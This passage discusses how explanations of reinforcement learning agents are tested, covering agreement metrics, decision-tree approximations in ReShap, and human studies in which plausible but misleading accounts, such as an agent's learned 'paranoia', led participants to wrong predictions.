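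Test questions drawn from ordinary play may never include a state where a false account predicts the wrong action. If the account is wrong in 5 per cent of the states an agent usually visits, it would pass a test of eight randomly chosen states about two times in three, since 0.95⁸ = 0.66. The test would need 59 states to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. A researcher who knows where two accounts disagree needs only one state to separate them, provided the agent behaves consistently.

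*ReShap* (2026) illustrates that agreement can be weak evidence of faithfulness when an agent's behaviour hardly varies. It approximates trained agents with simpler models, such as decision trees, and measures how often the two choose the same action. In two of its Atari games, one agent's recorded play contained only one distinct action. An explanation that always predicted that action would match the agent on every recorded screen, whatever reason it gave.

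The questions in *ReShap*'s human study came from one of the decision trees. People who answer such questions correctly have understood the tree, but whether they have understood the agent depends on how closely the tree matches it in the states the questions describe.

Even predicting an agent's actions correctly in every possible state would not confirm a trajectory attribution, because agents can learn the same policy from different trajectories. The tests by Kim and colleagues can therefore check the claim that an agent's goal is to get iron, but not the claim that it learned this goal from particular trajectories.

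### How plausible accounts mislead

People readily attribute goals to an agent they are watching. Anderson and colleagues encouraged this by introducing saliency maps as "where the eyeballs of the AI fall", and one participant wrote that the agent would "throw itself" at a target. Such language can be a useful summary, but it also leads people to expect the agent to act as a person with that goal would. Most participants expected the agent to deal with the tank, perhaps because a player who cared about an ally would have done so.

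In the same study, the trained agent's behaviour was right but suggested a misleading explanation. The agent seemed to attack its friends only when it had no alternative, but its value estimates included large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, it sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, so its learning algorithm included penalties for future accidents in the estimates. These penalties remained after training, when the random actions had stopped. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". An observer might reasonably conclude instead that the agent was protecting its friends. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the paranoia, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

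People also scrutinise an explanation less when it fits what they expect. Huber and colleagues point out that people often assume a Pacman agent that survives longer will score more points. An aggressive agent can score more because blue ghosts are worth so much. Participants who had correctly identified an agent's favourite object could still choose the wrong agent for the task, because they judged its strategy by their own idea of good play. In the grid study, a run that led sensibly to the goal would likewise have received less scrutiny than one that influenced the agent but looked irrelevant.

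*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* describes a study in which people watched an agent on a grid and predicted how it would behave from unfamiliar starting positions. Showing them more varied runs helped in one of two tasks, but no group did consistently well. Some participants seemed to assume that an agent that succeeds in one situation will succeed everywhere, and others seemed to assume that it always acts the same way in the same state. The runs people are shown usually don't include cases that could correct these impressions.

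A trajectory attribution can be tested by asking people to predict what an agent would do if it were retrained without the cited runs. If readers were shown the direct run as the explanation for the move right at (1,1), most would probably predict a different move without that run, but the retrained agent would still move right. Deshmukh and colleagues could have asked such questions about whole clusters, because they had already trained an agent without each one, but they showed participants only the trajectories.
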